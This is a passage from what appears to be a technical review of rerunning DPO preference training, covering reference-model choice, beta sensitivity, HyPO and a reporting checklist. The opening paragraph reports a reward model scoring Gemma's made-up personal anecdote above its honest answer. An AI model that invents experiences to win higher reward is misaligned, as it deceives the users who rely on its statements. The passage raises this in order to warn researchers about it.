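A higher reward doesn't always mean a better answer. One prompt asks for an event in which "you" had a positive effect on somebody's life. Gemma's own response explains that a language model has no such experiences, and ArmoRM gives it a reward of 0.08. When the response starts with "A few years ago", Gemma invents a story about tutoring a girl in maths, and the reward rises to 0.23. Training on that pair would teach the model to make up a past. Anyone who uses the method in a rerun should check honesty as well as win rates.

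Wang and colleagues also tried always taking the chosen response from the stronger model and the rejected one from the checkpoint. They discarded any pair that ArmoRM ranked the other way, but the result was still worse than using the checkpoint's own pairs. A similar arrangement without a judge did badly in the safety experiments in *More is Less*, so adding a judge doesn't seem to be enough to fix the problem.

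### Changing the reference model

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) varied the reference model while keeping the starting checkpoint fixed. It ran DPO on UltraFeedback from two checkpoints, Zephyr's Mistral-7B SFT model and Tulu 2 7B, which is based on Llama 2. The table gives the best length-controlled win rate across several values of $\beta$.

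| Checkpoint | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as reference | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B SFT | 7.6 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.5 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

A stronger reference helped each checkpoint only when it came from a related family, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the two models need to be similar. They tested only two checkpoints and two references, so this is more a hypothesis than a finding. The improvement may also have little to do with the preference pairs. DPO moves a model towards the reference's distribution, adjusted for reward, so a better reference gives it a better model to copy. With a stronger reference, Mistral did best at $\beta = 1$, a hundred times the best value when it was its own reference, and it scored 20.3, close to the reference's 20.6.

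Their search over $\beta$ found that the best setting for one model can make another worse. With each checkpoint as its own reference, Mistral did best at $\beta = 0.01$. The same value lowered Tulu 2 to 7.9, below its starting score, whereas $\beta = 0.02$ raised it to 10.5. Someone who tried only Mistral's best setting on Tulu 2 would have wrongly concluded that the preference pairs were harmful. At $\beta = 0.005$, Tulu 2 stopped producing usable text, while Mistral still scored 12.4.

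*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) updates the reference model during training, either by blending in a share of the trained model's parameters at every step or by copying the whole model across at fixed intervals. An SFT checkpoint of Llama-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback's released pairs scored 18.2 with plain DPO, 27.3 with blending and 27.7 with copying. Updating the reference too fast makes results worse. In tests of Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred plain DPO in 75% of comparisons when the blended share was 0.8.

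Yuan and colleagues later tested the moving reference against DPO baselines they had tuned themselves. The gain was 7.5 points for the Llama-3 SFT checkpoint but only 2.3 for the Mistral one. Their own method, HyPO, treats the reference as neutral when it favours the rejected response and otherwise leaves the DPO loss unchanged. Suppose $\beta = 1$, the reference gives the rejected response a log-probability 3 higher than the chosen one, and training has cut that gap to 1. The model still ranks the pair wrongly, but DPO already gives it a gradient weight of only 0.12, compared with 0.73 under HyPO.

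HyPO corrects disagreement between the reference model and the preference labels, which can arise even when the checkpoint being trained wrote both responses. The full method beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points across the paper's Llama-3 tests, and by 4.7 points without its two extras, a stronger reference and an added margin. Gains of this size from the same released pairs suggest that some disappointing reruns have a problem with the reference or $\beta$ that new pairs wouldn't fix.

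### What a rerun should report

Four groups ran plain DPO on UltraFeedback, starting from Mistral-7B fine-tuned on UltraChat. Their AlpacaEval 2 scores were 15.1 (Meng and colleagues), 16.3 (Liu and colleagues), 20.6 (Zhou and colleagues) and 22.6 (Yuan and colleagues), a spread wider than the gain from WPO. Even before further training, two of the groups measured the same downloaded SFT checkpoint at 7.6 and 9.5.

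Matrenok and colleagues list some likely causes. AlpacaEval doesn't fix how a model samples its answers, so one group may always take the most probable token while another searches for the best temperature. Some researchers search more settings for their own method than for the baseline, or don't say how they chose the final model. Training libraries have also had bugs in how they handle the token that ends a response, and some of these bugs left models unable to stop writing. Changing the base model makes this problem more likely, because models differ in their end tokens and chat formats.

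A rerun is much easier to interpret if its report includes:

- the exact starting checkpoint, its SFT data, any earlier preference training, and its score under the same evaluation as the final model;
- the model that wrote each side of the pairs, the number of samples per prompt, the selection rule, the judge and any filtering;
- the consistency weights of the chosen and rejected responses under the new checkpoint, next to those of its own samples;
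- the reference model, the learning rates and values of $\beta$ tried, and the data used to choose among them;
- the chat format, the end token, the sampling settings at test time, the judge's version and the average answer length;
- the number of training runs and the variation between them;
- a control run on the checkpoint's own responses to the same prompts, labelled by the same judge.

If the group also applies a repair, it should test the repair on the control pairs, which come from the checkpoint itself. If the repair improves results with those pairs as much as with the released ones, as SFT did for Llama on Magpie-Air, it probably helps for some reason other than correcting the mismatch.
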